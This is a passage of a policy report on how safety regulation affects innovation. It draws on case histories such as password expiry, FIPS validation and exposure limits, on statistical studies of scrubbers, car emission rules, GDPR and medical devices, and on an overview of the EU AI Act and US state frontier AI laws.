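For decades many organisations made people change their passwords every few months, so that a stolen password would soon stop working. Guidance that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies in the early 2000s helped make this normal, and many companies copied it.

Zhang, Monrose and Reiter, computer scientists at the University of North Carolina, tested the idea in *The Security of Modern Password Expiration* (2010). Their university had required a new password every three months. They obtained 4 to 15 successive scrambled passwords from each of more than 10,000 defunct accounts and cracked about 60% of the passwords. For 7,752 accounts, they had cracked a password that the user later replaced. They then wrote software that tried to guess the replacement by making small changes to the old password, such as adding one to a number at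 the end.

The software guessed the next password in fewer than five attempts for 17% of these accounts. An attacker who had also stolen the file of scrambled passwords could find the current password for 41% of accounts, in about three seconds each.

The study is persuasive because it tested forced changes where they are supposed to help, when an attacker already has an old password. But the researchers could only study accounts with at least one password they could crack, so the results probably exaggerate the danger for people who choose strong passwords. More than half the accounts withstood the quick attack, so forced changes gave some protection, but much less than their supporters assumed. People also tend to choose weaker passwords when they know they will soon have to change them.

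NIST reversed its advice in June 2017, seven years after the study. It told agencies that they should not require regular password changes, but must require a change when there is evidence that someone has stolen the password. Its 2025 revision changed "should not" to "shall not". However, the payment card industry's security standard, which shops accept by contract, still calls for a change every 90 days when a password is the only protection, unless the company continuously analyses the security of its accounts.

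### Validated encryption

American agencies must protect sensitive data with cryptographic modules (software or hardware that encrypts data) that have passed tests under a federal standard called FIPS 140. The certificate covers the version that the laboratory tested, so if the developer fixes a flaw, the new version may no longer count as validated.

This caused trouble in 2007 for OpenSSL, free encryption software that much of the internet uses. A mistake in a self-test made the validated version's random numbers far too predictable, and its encryption easier to break. The ordinary version did not have the flaw. Marquess (2007), in *Flaw in OpenSSL FIPS Object Module v1.1.1*, told users that the developers could not patch it in the usual way because of the validation programme. Re-approval could take four to six months, according to Linux Today's *When Worlds Collide*, and the committee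 that reviewed the laboratories' results had six members. During that time, an agency that followed the rule would have had weaker protection than a member of the public using the ordinary version.

A later bug in a validated version of the OpenSSL module disabled one of its random number generators. The developers chose not to fix it, partly because changing a validated module took so much money and effort. The bug showed that nobody was using that generator, so it was harmless, but the module had passed validation with a component that could not run.

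Validation still has value, since NIST found early in the programme that about half of the modules submitted for testing had security flaws, which the developers then corrected. The problem is treating anything untested as worthless. NIST's *Cryptographic Module Validation Program* page stated in 2020 that unvalidated encryption provided no protection, as if the data were plain text. Under that view, a validated module with a known flaw is better than a repaired version that has not been revalidated.

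Federal policy has moved away from this. FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for federal agencies, explained in *Strengthening the Use of Cryptography to Secure Federal Cloud Systems* (2024) that providers may need to patch faster than anyone can re-validate the software. In its January 2025 policy, FedRAMP generally prefers a patched module without a certificate to a certified one with known vulnerabilities, except where the provider has already contained the danger in other ways (FedRAMP, 2025). Its *Cryptographic Module Use* (2026) rules accept "update streams", meaning later versions of a module that NIST has validated. An update that adds a new encryption algorithm does not qualify, because no laboratory has tested that algorithm.

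The change came more than 17 years after the OpenSSL flaw, and there is still a queue for certificates. NIST scheduled all remaining certificates under the old version of the standard, FIPS 140-2, to move to a "historical" list on 21 September 2026. In July 2026, 285 modules were waiting for review under its replacement, FIPS 140-3, and laboratories were testing another 234. FedRAMP told providers whose new module was still in the queue that they could keep the old one or switch early to the new one, and should record either choice as an open vulnerability. NIST softened the deadline by letting agencies keep using historical modules in existing systems.

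### Limits that became an easy minimum

In 1971, its first year, OSHA adopted limits for several hundred chemicals in workplace air. Congress had let it skip the usual procedure for two years so it could start quickly, and most of the numbers came from a list that an association of industrial hygienists had published in 1968. In 1989 OSHA tried to catch up with a single rule that tightened 212 limits and added 164. A federal appeals court struck down the rule in 1992 because OSHA had not shown, for each substance, that existing exposure posed a significant risk and that industry could meet the new limit. Most of the 1971 limits are still in force, and OSHA says many of them are inadequate.

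None of them prevents a factory from doing better, as the table shows by comparison with the other cases.

| Rule | Better method or knowledge | When the rule changed | Could firms act on it earlier? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Headlamp standard | Adaptive beams, in Europe from 2006 | 2022 | No |
| Small-aircraft certification | New instruments, parachutes, electric motors | 2017 | Yes, with case-by-case approval |
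| Emergency-cooling calculation | Realistic models | 1988 | Mostly not |
| Regular password changes | Evidence in 2010 that they help little | 2017 and 2025 | Not where a rule bound them |
| Validated encryption | Patched versions | 2025, for federal cloud services | Only by giving up certified status |
| 1971 exposure limits | Newer evidence of harm | Mostly unchanged | Yes |

An outdated minimum standard can do more damage than a rule that blocks improvements. The 1971 limit for beryllium, a light metal that causes a serious lung disease, was 2 micrograms per cubic metre of air. OSHA cut it to 0.2 in 2017 and expected the change to prevent about 90 deaths a year. Employers could have protected their workers better than the old limit required at any time in those 46 years, but many didn't do so.

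Repealing the old headlamp standard would have let carmakers sell adaptive beams, but repealing the beryllium limit in 2000 would have removed what little pressure there was to limit exposure. Someone who wants more safety should therefore ask for a rule like the first to be loosened or made more general, and for a rule like the second to be tightened. Either change requires an agency to reopen the rule, and many of these cases stalled at that step.

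### Why old rules stay in force

When regulators approve a fixed version of a product, the developer must apply again for every improvement. Each application takes money and time, so the developer has a reason to save up small fixes or skip them. The problem is worst where flaws appear faster than officials can review the repairs, as in software. Aircraft designs change slowly enough that case-by-case approval works for big inventions.

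A rule that cites a specific edition of a standard stays tied to that edition. Appendix K still relies on the draft heat standard of 1971. The Federal Register (2019) notice announcing FIPS 140-3 adopted international standards from 2012 and 2017, so one was already seven years old. In November 2021 Congress ordered NHTSA to allow adaptive beams and defined them by an industry standard of June 2016, although the industry had published a revision in March 2021. Congress did let NHTSA use a later version.

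Agencies have a good reason to cite a fixed edition of a private standard. If a regulation automatically adopted later editions, a private committee could change the law without public comment, so federal publishing rules limit the regulation to the edition the government approved. The FAA avoided being tied to an old edition by putting the goal in the regulation and accepting standards separately. Numbers written into a statute, such as the computing thresholds in AI laws, can also go out of date.

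Slow rulemaking prolongs both problems. Many American legal scholars think rulemaking has "ossified", a case that Thomas McGarity, a law professor at the University of Texas, made in a 1992 article. Since the 1970s, courts, presidents and Congress have required more analysis and review of each rule. According to these scholars, agencies have responded by writing fewer rules, taking longer over them and avoiding revisions.

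Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee of the University of Wisconsin tested this claim statistically. Their 2010 study covered rules across the federal government from 1983 to 2006 and examined whether extra procedural requirements were associated with fewer or slower rules. Their 2012 study followed the Interior Department from 1950 to 1990, a period that began before most of the requirements existed. In both studies they found little sign of serious ossification, as agencies continued to issue many rules fairly quickly.

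Richard Pierce, a law professor at George Washington University, replied that the Interior Department was a poor test because few of its rules involve the high stakes and expensive litigation that slow an agency down. OSHA's record supports this. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported in 2012 that OSHA's major standards since 1981 had taken more than seven years to issue on average, and one had taken 19.

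Counts of finished rules also leave out those that an agency never starts. After the 1992 court decision, OSHA did not try another general update of its exposure limits, and data on the speed of rulemaking do not include that choice. Measuring from the formal proposal can mislead as well. NHTSA issued its final headlamp rule three years and four months after proposing it, but Toyota had already waited five and a half years for the proposal.

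The Yackees are probably right about the typical rule, which is routine and attracts little opposition. Technical safety rules are different because the agency has to defend each number with evidence and the affected companies can afford to sue. But procedure doesn't explain all of the delay. NIST's password guidance didn't have to go through formal rulemaking, and it still took seven years to catch up with the evidence. NHTSA had already done the research on headlamps, and it published its rule within three months of Congress demanding action. How much an agency's leaders and Congress care about a rule seems to matter about as much as the procedure, and an outdated rule that causes no scandal can go a long time without their attention.

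## Statistical studies of regulation and innovation

To avoid the selection bias of case histories, economists have collected data on whole industries, or on every product of a certain type, and estimated how much of an observed change a rule caused. Patents on sulphur controls surged after the United States began to limit sulphur pollution, but patents on some medical devices surged after the American regulator relaxed its rules. These results contradict each other less than they seem to, given what the researchers counted.

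### What researchers count

Spending on research and development measures effort, but companies seldom report how much of it went to safety. Counts of new products show what reached the market. Accident reports measure safety most directly, though they depend on people filing them and on how many people use the product. Researchers use patents most, because patent offices record the date, owner and technology of each one, and American records go back to the 1790s.

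A count of patents gives a worthless invention the same weight as a brilliant one. Firms' willingness to patent also changes over the years, for instance when patent law changes. Patents are hard to assign to industries because patent offices file them by technology. Jaffe and Palmer point out in *Environmental Regulation and Innovation* that if General Motors invented a digital controller for fuel injectors, official statistics would probably credit the electronics industry. Searches by patent class can also miss many relevant patents. Taylor, Rubin and Hounshell (2005) found in *Regulation as the Mother of Innovation* that the classes Lanjouw and Mody used for industrial air pollution in a prominent 1996 study left out almost 94% of the sulphur-control patents found by a keyword search.

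To isolate a rule's effect, researchers usually look for a comparison group. Suppose a regulator relaxes the rules for one type of device, and patents on it rise from 8 a year to 20, while patents on similar devices whose rules did not change rise from 8 to 12. The estimated effect is 8 patents a year, which is the 12 extra patents minus the 4 that would probably have come anyway. This method, which economists call difference-in-differences, works only if the two groups would otherwise have followed the same trend, so researchers check that they did so before the change.

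### Sulphur scrubbers

A scrubber passes a power plant's exhaust through a chemical, usually limestone, that binds the sulphur dioxide. Scrubbers are useful to economists because the US government tried very different policies on the same pollutant. From 1955 it mostly paid for research. From 1971 new plants had to meet an emission limit, which they could do by burning low-sulphur coal. A 1977 law required scrubbers, and rules issued in 1979 carried it out by making new plants remove 70–90% of their sulphur. In 1990 Congress replaced this requirement with tradable allowances.

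Research money alone did little to advance sulphur control. London power stations had used scrubbers as early as 1926, but in 1971 American power plants had only three commercial scrubbers. Taylor and colleagues collected 2,681 American patents relevant to sulphur control and found that inventors filed no more than four a year until the late 1960s and at least 76 a year after 1970.

Taylor and colleagues then tested how closely the yearly number of patents followed government action. Laws and regulations, together with a serious but failed 1987 attempt to pass a new law, accounted for 39% of the variation, while public research spending accounted for 4%. In a smaller and more precise set of 1,237 patents granted from 1975 on, regulatory events accounted for 64% and public research spending for almost nothing.

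These percentages probably overstate the gap. Taylor and colleagues represented regulation with variables that they switched on when inventors were likely to be responding strongly to the government and off when things returned to normal. Choosing the timing makes it easier to match the peaks in a graph, and they had no such choice with the spending figures. Even without a regression, though, the jump around 1970 is convincing, and so is the peak in 1988, when Congress had passed nothing new but was considering bills on acid rain. Experts the researchers interviewed strongly believed that inventors were anticipating a new law.

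Public money also helped in ways that aren't recorded in patents. In 1972 the EPA paid for three prototype scrubbers at a power plant run by the Tennessee Valley Authority, a government-owned utility. Taylor and colleagues describe them as key to the scrubbers now in use around the world. The agency also funded a conference where plant operators, equipment makers and researchers traded practical advice. Early scrubbers clogged so badly that crews sometimes had to clear them with jackhammers or dynamite, and operators learned from experience how to prevent this. In data from 88 plants, the cost of running scrubbers fell by 17% each time the total power generated with them doubled.

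The strictness of the 1979 rules changed what people invented. Cleaning coal before burning it removes less than 30% of the sulphur, so cleaning alone could no longer meet the rules for a new plant. Patents on coal cleaning fell steeply, while work increased on dry scrubbers, a cheaper design that removes 80–90% of the sulphur.

Popp (2001), in *Pollution Control Innovations and the Clean Air Act of 1990*, noted that there were fewer patents on sulphur control after 1990 than before, although theory predicted that tradable allowances would encourage more invention than a scrubber requirement. Popp therefore studied the patents' effects, using data on 180 scrubbers that American plants installed between 1973 and 1997. For each year, Popp estimated the stock of useful knowledge from past patents, assuming that a patent takes time to spread, matters most about four years after it is granted,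 and then becomes obsolete. Popp then tested whether scrubbers installed when the stock was larger removed more sulphur or cost less to run, controlling for differences in the rules and the price of low-sulphur coal.

| | Patents from before 1990 | Patents from the 1990s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gain in sulphur removal from one patent | 0.0003 percentage points | 0.024 percentage points |
| Gain from a typical year's patents | 0.02–0.03 points | 1.58 points |
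| Yearly saving per scrubber from one patent | $4,077 | $6,445 |

A scrubber cost about $3 million a year to run, and inventors were getting roughly 70 patents a year, so the savings from their inventions accumulated. Popp estimated that a patent from before 1990 eventually saved the industry about $6 million, while American firms spent about $1.5 million on research per patent. These inventions did not make the air cleaner. Plants that had to remove 90% of their sulfur dioxide gained nothing by removing 95%, so inventors worked on making 90% removal cheaper. After 1990, a plant that removed more could sell its spare allowances. Of the 26 scrubbers that Popp assigns to the new system, 19 removed at least 95%, compared with 7 of 41 under the 1979 rules.

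It is less clear that new inventions caused the improvement. Taylor and colleagues report that the best scrubbers already removed 95% of sulphur dioxide by 1989, and 15 scrubbers in Popp's data that came under earlier rules, or none, also removed 95%. Trading may mainly have given plants a reason to buy high-performing scrubbers that were already on the market. The estimate for 1990s patents also rests on a few scrubbers from a few years. Popp predicted the stock of those patents partly from a time trend, so anything else that improved steadily during the 1990s could have inflated the estimate. In Popp's favour, patents from the 1970s still had almost no effect on removal when Popp assumed that their effect peaked after 17 years.

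Popp concludes that trading led to less innovation but made it more useful. Taylor and colleagues prefer performance standards that the government revisits every five years or so, because under trading a dirty plant can buy allowances instead of cutting its emissions. They add that the 1990 law eliminated the expected market for dry scrubbers, since most plants found it cheaper to switch to lower-sulfur coal. A standard that rises on a schedule would also address Popp's objection, because a plant or supplier that exceeded 90% removal would be ready for the next limit.

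The 1979 rules also gave power companies a reason to keep old plants running instead of replacing them, because the rules applied only to new or heavily modified plants. Neither patents nor removal rates show this weakness.

### Spending, patents and suppliers

Jaffe and Palmer's 1997 study used a yearly government survey of what firms across American manufacturing spent on controlling pollution. It compared each industry with itself over time, removing changes that affected all industries in the same year. When an industry's compliance spending rose, its R&D spending rose soon afterwards, but its patenting did not, even after allowing for trends in patenting by foreign firms in the same industry.

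The extra research may have been routine engineering that produced nothing worth patenting, or the inventions may have come from other companies. Taylor and colleagues object that Jaffe and Palmer's method treats the regulated firms as the only inventors, though specialist suppliers invent much of the pollution equipment. Jaffe and Palmer did not claim to test the Porter hypothesis, and they were modest about their results, partly because compliance spending is a poor measure of stringency. A firm that finds a clever way to comply spends less, so a strict rule can look mild.

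Gessner (2026), in *Environmental Regulation in the Car Industry and Technological Change Among Suppliers*, studied whether regulatory pressure on a carmaker changed what its suppliers invented. European rules limited the carbon dioxide (CO2) emissions of each carmaker's average new car to 130 grams per kilometre in 2015 and 95 in 2020. A simple comparison would mislead, because a carmaker that decides to build electric cars both lowers its emissions and looks for suppliers who understand batteries.

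Gessner avoided this problem by using the 2015 scandal over Volkswagen's test cheating. Diesel cars emitted less CO2 per kilometre than petrol cars, so many carmakers relied on them to meet the target. After the scandal, buyers turned away from diesel, and its market share fell from more than 50% in 2014 to 34% in 2019. The carmakers that had relied most on diesel were then further from the 2020 target, although the target had not changed. When a carmaker's distance from its target grew by one percentage point, its suppliers applied for 12.6% more patents on low- and zero-emission technology the next year, or about 1.5 extra patents for the average supplier.

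The design assumes that suppliers of diesel-dependent carmakers were otherwise similar to other suppliers. This is debatable, since a company that makes diesel parts has to find new business when diesel sales fall, whatever the law requires. Gessner tested whether direct financial damage to suppliers from the scandal explained the effect, and ruled this out. The effect came mainly from suppliers that already had relevant expertise, so the rule seems to have expanded existing research programmes more than it created new ones.

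Earlier research on fuel economy and CO2 standards had found no reliable effect on patents. Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2021), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, suspected that this was because researchers had used the level of the standard, which is a poor measure of how hard it is to meet. A study that groups weak standards with strict ones can easily miss an effect. Rozendaal and Vollebergh instead used the gap between the average carmaker's current emissions and the latest announced target, counting it only when the target was mandatory and tighter than current performance. With this measure, standards were strongly linked to patents on electric and hydrogen cars between 2000 and 2016. Fuel taxes seemed to matter too, but fuel prices before tax did not.

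Neither study shows how much cleaner the cars became, and official ratings would not settle it, given the gaming that Reynaert found.

### When rules deter firms and products

Rules can also reduce innovation by making it more expensive to grow or to launch a product. French firms with 50 or more employees must set up a works council with a budget of at least 0.3% of payroll, create a health and safety committee and appoint a union representative. Aghion, Bergeaud and Van Reenen found in *The Impact of Regulation on Innovation* that the share of firms that innovate drops sharply just below 50 employees. Innovation tends to make a firm grow, and a firm just below the threshold may avoid growing because it would then have to meet these requirements.

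Firms near the threshold could differ in other ways, so Aghion and colleagues also looked at what happened when a firm's export markets grew. Firms normally patent more when demand rises, but those just under the threshold responded much less. The researchers then used an economic model to estimate that, nationally, the rules worked like a 2.6% tax on profits and reduced total innovation by 5.7%, which lowered annual growth from 1.7% to 1.6%. The drop near the threshold is solid evidence, but the national estimate depends heavily on the model.

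The loss was confined to incremental patents. A firm that will cross the threshold anyway gains more by doing so with a big success, so it has less reason to give up an ambitious project. Aghion and colleagues studied employment rules, which set no technical target, so their result is weak evidence about the effects of a demanding safety standard. It is more relevant to where a law sets its thresholds. An AI law that applies above a compute threshold, for example, could lead some developers to stay just below it.

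The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, took effect in May 2018 with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of a company's revenue, whichever is larger. Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, followed 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps disappeared when the law took effect, and the number of new apps per quarter fell by 47.2%. The number of new apps that became successful also fell, by more than 40%, according to *Impacts of the European Union's Data Protection Regulations*, an NBER summary of the research.

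GDPR covers any company that handles Europeans' data, wherever it is based, so Janßen and colleagues had no good group of unaffected apps for comparison. Researchers at the University of Oxford (2022) replied that the study therefore probably overestimated the exits, and that other factors might explain them better. They are right that a simple before-and-after comparison can't separate the law's effect from the effects of anything else that happened to the store that spring.

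A survey of 650 German developers points to a smaller effect. One in seven said they had removed an app because of the new requirements and costs, and one in eleven had decided not to launch an app they had developed. Developers who had already left the business did not answer, so the true figures may be higher. More than a third said they did not know enough about the law's details. One developer had withdrawn several small apps partly because the legal position was unclear, a result of vague drafting as much as of strictness.

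The law was meant to protect privacy, and the apps did become less intrusive, though this partly continued an earlier trend. An app that disappeared because its business depended on selling users' data counts as lost innovation in the study, even though its disappearance may have benefited users.

### Medical devices under lighter rules

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sorts medical devices into three classes. A Class III device generally needs approval based on clinical evidence, which costs a firm about $75 million on average. For a Class II device, a firm usually has to show that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, at an average cost of $24 million. For a Class I device, a firm generally only has to register its facility. The FDA sometimes moves a type of device to a lower class once its risks are better understood.

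Rogers (2025), in *Regulating the Innovators*, used the FDA's reclassifications of medical devices to estimate how regulation affects innovation and safety. Firms find the timing of these changes hard to predict; the reclassification of soft contact lenses, for example, took almost ten years. Rogers compared the reclassified devices with similar devices in the same medical field, devices that the FDA reclassified later, and devices with similar numbers of patents beforehand. The groups had followed similar trends before the changes.

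After the FDA moved twelve device types from Class III to Class II on its own initiative, patents on them and submissions of new devices rose by 140% to 337%, depending on the comparison. The number of firms submitting their first device rose by 600%, but from a base of one firm every ten years for each device type. Small firms and firms with little experience of the FDA responded most. For devices that moved from Class II to Class I, patents rose by 62%, though this could have been chance in Rogers's preferred comparison. The price of procedures that used these devices fell by 32%.

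Rogers is unusual in also measuring harm, using the FDA's database of injuries and deaths connected with devices. Rogers found no consistent change in harm among devices that moved from Class III to Class II, though hospitalisations may have risen. Fiedler, in *Comments on "Regulating the Innovators"*, called the harm results in an earlier draft mixed in sign and somewhat noisy. With twelve device types, a moderate increase in injuries would be hard to detect.

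Among devices that moved from Class II to Class I, reported hospitalisations were 61–71% lower than Rogers would have expected. Deaths probably fell too, from an average of 0.2 a year for each device type. The chance that a device had at least one new patent mentioning safety roughly doubled.

Rogers attributes the improvement in these devices' safety mostly to lawsuits, rather than to less regulation by itself. On this account, the threat of lawsuits gave firms a stronger incentive to make devices safe than the regulation it replaced. In the 1990s a firm whose Class II device had passed the FDA's review could often use this as a defence in court, but it lost the defence when the device moved to Class I. Larger companies, which have more to lose in a lawsuit, improved the most. When the FDA relaxed the rules for another group of devices in 2015, firms had already lost the defence, and safety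 did not improve.

The injury reports may be unreliable, because a firm that has just become easier to sue may be less willing to report an injury that could be used against it. Rogers replies that the FDA enforces reporting strictly and that the 2015 change had no effect on reports. But the 2015 change did not alter those firms' exposure to lawsuits, so it can't show whether that exposure affects reporting. Rogers also found more patents that mentioned safety, which is some evidence that the improvement was real.

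The results apply to devices that the FDA already considered relatively safe. Rogers finds that relaxing the rules works better for older types of device, whose ways of failing are well known. The estimated effect on the share of reports that are serious becomes favourable when a device type is about 30 years old for a move from Class III to Class II, and about 63 years old for a move from Class II to Class I. These ages are rough because they come from straight lines fitted through scattered data. The general pattern is plausible, since regulators learn most from testing before sale when nobody yet knows how a product fails. Rogers also suggests that the government could require small firms to carry liability insurance, because a firm that would go bankrupt has less to fear from a lawsuit.

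### Innovation and safety do not always move together

| Policy | Patents or new products | Harm |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scrubber requirement, 1979 | Many patents, lower costs | Removal mostly stayed near the required level |
| Sulphur trading, 1990 | Fewer patents | New scrubbers removed more sulphur |
| European CO2 limits for cars | More clean patents from suppliers | Not measured |
| French rules at 50 employees | 5.7% less innovation | Not measured |
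| GDPR | 47% fewer new apps | Apps less intrusive, partly from an earlier trend |
| Devices moved from Class III to II | Patents more than doubled | No clear change |
| Devices moved from Class II to I | Perhaps more patents | Fewer reported injuries |

The studies agree that firms respond to the particular incentive a rule gives them. They disagree on whether regulation raises or lowers innovation, mostly because they examined different kinds of rules. Few customers pay extra for a power plant with cleaner exhaust, so without a rule there was hardly any market for scrubbers. Patients and hospitals already wanted better medical devices, but inventors had to go through FDA review before selling them. A rule that creates demand for a safety technology tends to increase patents on it, while a rule that requires approval for every new product tends to reduce patents on those products.

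A count of all innovation can't show whether people became safer. In the sulphur case, the clearest example, patents fell while the performance of new scrubbers improved, so patent counts alone would have made the 1990 law look like a failure. Similarly, if a rule made firms move researchers from new features to testing, total R&D would stay the same and new products might fall, even if the rule worked as intended.

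None of these studies covers AI. Counting investment in AI companies or the number of models released after a new law would have the same weakness as counting apps, because it would measure the law's drawbacks but not its benefits. Patents would be an even worse measure of safety work for AI than for scrubbers, since AI researchers tend to publish their methods as papers and code or keep them inside the company. More useful measures would include the staff and computing power that developers assign to safety research, and how often their models cause harm. Finding a comparison group would also be difficult, because there are only a few frontier developers, and if they all sell in the same places, the same laws will apply to all of them.

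## What binding AI laws have done so far

The European Union's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose AI models since August 2025, and a California law has applied to frontier developers since January 2026. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws. These laws mainly require developers to publish and follow a safety framework and report serious incidents to the government. None of them requires a safety method that has yet to be invented or specifies which method developers must use.

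Congress is discussing bills but has passed nothing equivalent. A June 2026 federal executive order only lets companies volunteer their models for government testing before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

### Four similar laws

Under the AI Act, every developer of a general-purpose model must document it, publish a summary of its training data and have a policy for respecting copyright. Article 55 also requires developers of the most capable models to test them, reduce the risk of large-scale harm, secure them and report serious incidents to the European Commission, the EU's executive. The Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* lists chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control among these risks.

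Article 55 leaves most practical questions open, such as which tests to run. Independent experts drafted a code of practice with the details, which the European Commission published in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but a developer that declines must show compliance another way. Most of the relevant developers have signed, according to the Commission, but Meta publicly refused. The arrangement resembles the rewritten American rules for small aircraft.

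California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) requires developers to publish risk assessments and safety disclosures, report incidents and protect whistleblowers (Center Forward, 2026). It covers models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and follow it. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. In the EU, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*.

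| Law | Independent evaluation | Status in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, rules for the most capable models | Not in the Act, but the code expects it, with exceptions | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | Developer must disclose whether it used any | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Developer must disclose whether it used any | Signed December 2025, takes effect January 2027 |
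| Illinois SB 315 | Compulsory | Signed July 2026 |

The American laws are mild compared with what legislators first proposed. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, which would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely. CSIS finds that the heaviest state proposals failed and that the ones that became law mirrored what the industry already did. Twenty AI companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to adopt safety frameworks, so SB 53 required little that the leading developers had not already agreed to. It did change the consequence of breaking that promise, since a large developer that ignores its own published framework now breaks the law.

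Outside audits were the most contested requirement. New York legislators removed the audit requirement from their bill before the governor signed it. California legislators added one in July 2025 and later removed it. Illinois kept its requirement, and its law is the only one in the United States that requires independent audits, according to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*. The center expects many developers to meet the strictest common standard wherever their customers are, as companies did with GDPR, so the Illinois requirement may have effects beyond the state.

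None of this forces companies to develop new technology, and SB 53 was not meant to. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which AI changes so fast that an early rule may entrench a bad policy, while a late one may leave people exposed. SB 53 responds by letting companies design their own precautions, requiring them to disclose the evidence, and allowing the state to check it. If the law works as intended, it should first improve how risk is measured, and safety methods would improve only if someone acts on the measurements.

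### The EU postpones its high-risk rules

Most of the AI Act concerns "high-risk" systems, which are used for sensitive decisions, such as hiring, credit and policing, or built into regulated products, such as medical devices. Their makers must manage risks, check their data, keep logs, allow human oversight and run a quality management system. The Act came into force in August 2024 with different deadlines for the two kinds of system, and the EU moved both deadlines in July 2026.

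| Part of the AI Act | Original date | Current date |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| Power to enforce those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses, such as hiring | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The Act's high-risk duties are broad, and it relies on technical standards to make them concrete. Two private bodies, CEN and CENELEC, write the standards, and the Commission reviews them and lists those it approves in the EU's Official Journal. Once a standard is listed, regulators presume that a company following it complies with the corresponding part of the law, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. A company can comply without following a standard, but it then has to prove compliance without that presumption, which costs more.

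CEN and CENELEC planned to have the standards ready by August 2025, a year before the first deadline, but missed that date. Adam Leon Smith, one of the experts leading the work, has given several reasons for the delay. Smith writes in *Navigating the AI Act standards maze* that the joint committee has hundreds of experts from 35 countries and is the largest anyone in the field has seen. It needed broad consensus with few resources and a tight timetable. Smith adds that it also had to write standards in areas "where there is no existing state of the art".

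Smith blamed the delays on the difficulty of the work, such as squaring the protection of fundamental rights with existing international standards. He said it was an oversimplification to suspect large technology companies of stalling, as some people did (Bertuzzi, 2025, *We can't 'timebox' EU’s AI standard setting, expert warns*). He helped to lead the committee, so he is not a neutral judge of it, but his explanation is plausible. European standards for medical devices, radio equipment and cement have also run years late. In May 2025 the Commission acknowledged the committee's progress but told it to take responsibility for its work (Bertuzzi, 2025, *EU’s AI standard setters told to step up, while progress is acknowledged*).

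In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC (2025) took what they called exceptional measures to finish their AI standards by the end of 2026. A small group would complete the six most delayed drafts, and a draft that did well in public consultation could skip the formal vote. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned this could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

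Many member states had also not yet chosen the authorities that would enforce the law or the bodies that would certify products. The Commission missed its 2 February 2026 deadline for guidance on high-risk systems, according to Foxxe Labs' *EU AI Act Implementation Faces Further Delays as August 2026 Deadline Approaches*, which relays a Euractiv story.

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the AI Act's high-risk rules. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* describes the first version, which set latest start dates but let the Commission apply the rules sooner if it judged that adequate compliance tools existed. The final law has fixed dates. Parliament approved it on 16 June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. The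 member states approved it on 29 June, and it took effect on 27 July, six days before the high-risk rules were originally due to apply.

The fixed dates were probably an improvement. If the rules had started whenever the standards were ready, a company that disliked the rules and had experts on the standards committee would have had a reason to work slowly. A fixed date removes that reason, unless the company expects a second postponement.

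### Ahead of the technology or ahead of the rule-writers

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) attributes the delay almost entirely to administrative causes, namely late standards and guidance and the late creation of national authorities. It does not say that companies lacked the technology to comply. Carmakers in 1973, by contrast, had exhaust limits and a test but no catalyst that they were sure would last.

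The AI Act's code of practice for general-purpose models also came late, but it appeared three weeks before the duties began. With the detailed rules in place, the EU kept both of those dates. The comparison with high-risk systems is rough, because only a few dozen companies build general-purpose models, while a great many firms make or use high-risk systems and had reason to ask for relief.

The best argument against blaming the delay on slow rule-writing is Smith's remark about the missing state of the art. In some areas nobody had an agreed way to show that a system was safe enough, so the committee was being asked to do research as well as drafting. The order in which the standards arrived fits this, since the first to be finished covers quality management, which companies in many industries already practise. Digital Policy Alert records that CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026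 and that it gained legal effect on 14 October. That was ten weeks after the original deadline. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reports that two standards for keeping logs were still unfinished in June. But logging is possible with existing technology, so most of the delay still looks like slow rule-writing.

The EU's postponement applied to everyone, whether or not they had tried to comply. The extensions for car exhaust in 1973 and train control in 2015 came with conditions, but the EU attached none. A company that had spent money to be ready by August 2026 therefore gained no advantage over one that had waited.

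An exemption for existing products may have a larger effect. If a high-risk system is already on sale when the rules begin, its maker can keep selling new copies without complying, as long as the design does not change significantly. This gives companies a reason to launch before December 2027 and to put off major changes afterwards, including changes that would make the system safer. The American scrubber rules of 1979 gave power companies a similar reason to keep old plants running.

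### Compute thresholds

All of these laws use compute thresholds to pick out the most capable models. They measure compute in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations such as one multiplication. The Commission treats a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The AI Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. California's threshold is 10^26 FLOP, which a cluster of 25,000 chips, each performing 10^15 operations a second, would take about 46 days to reach.

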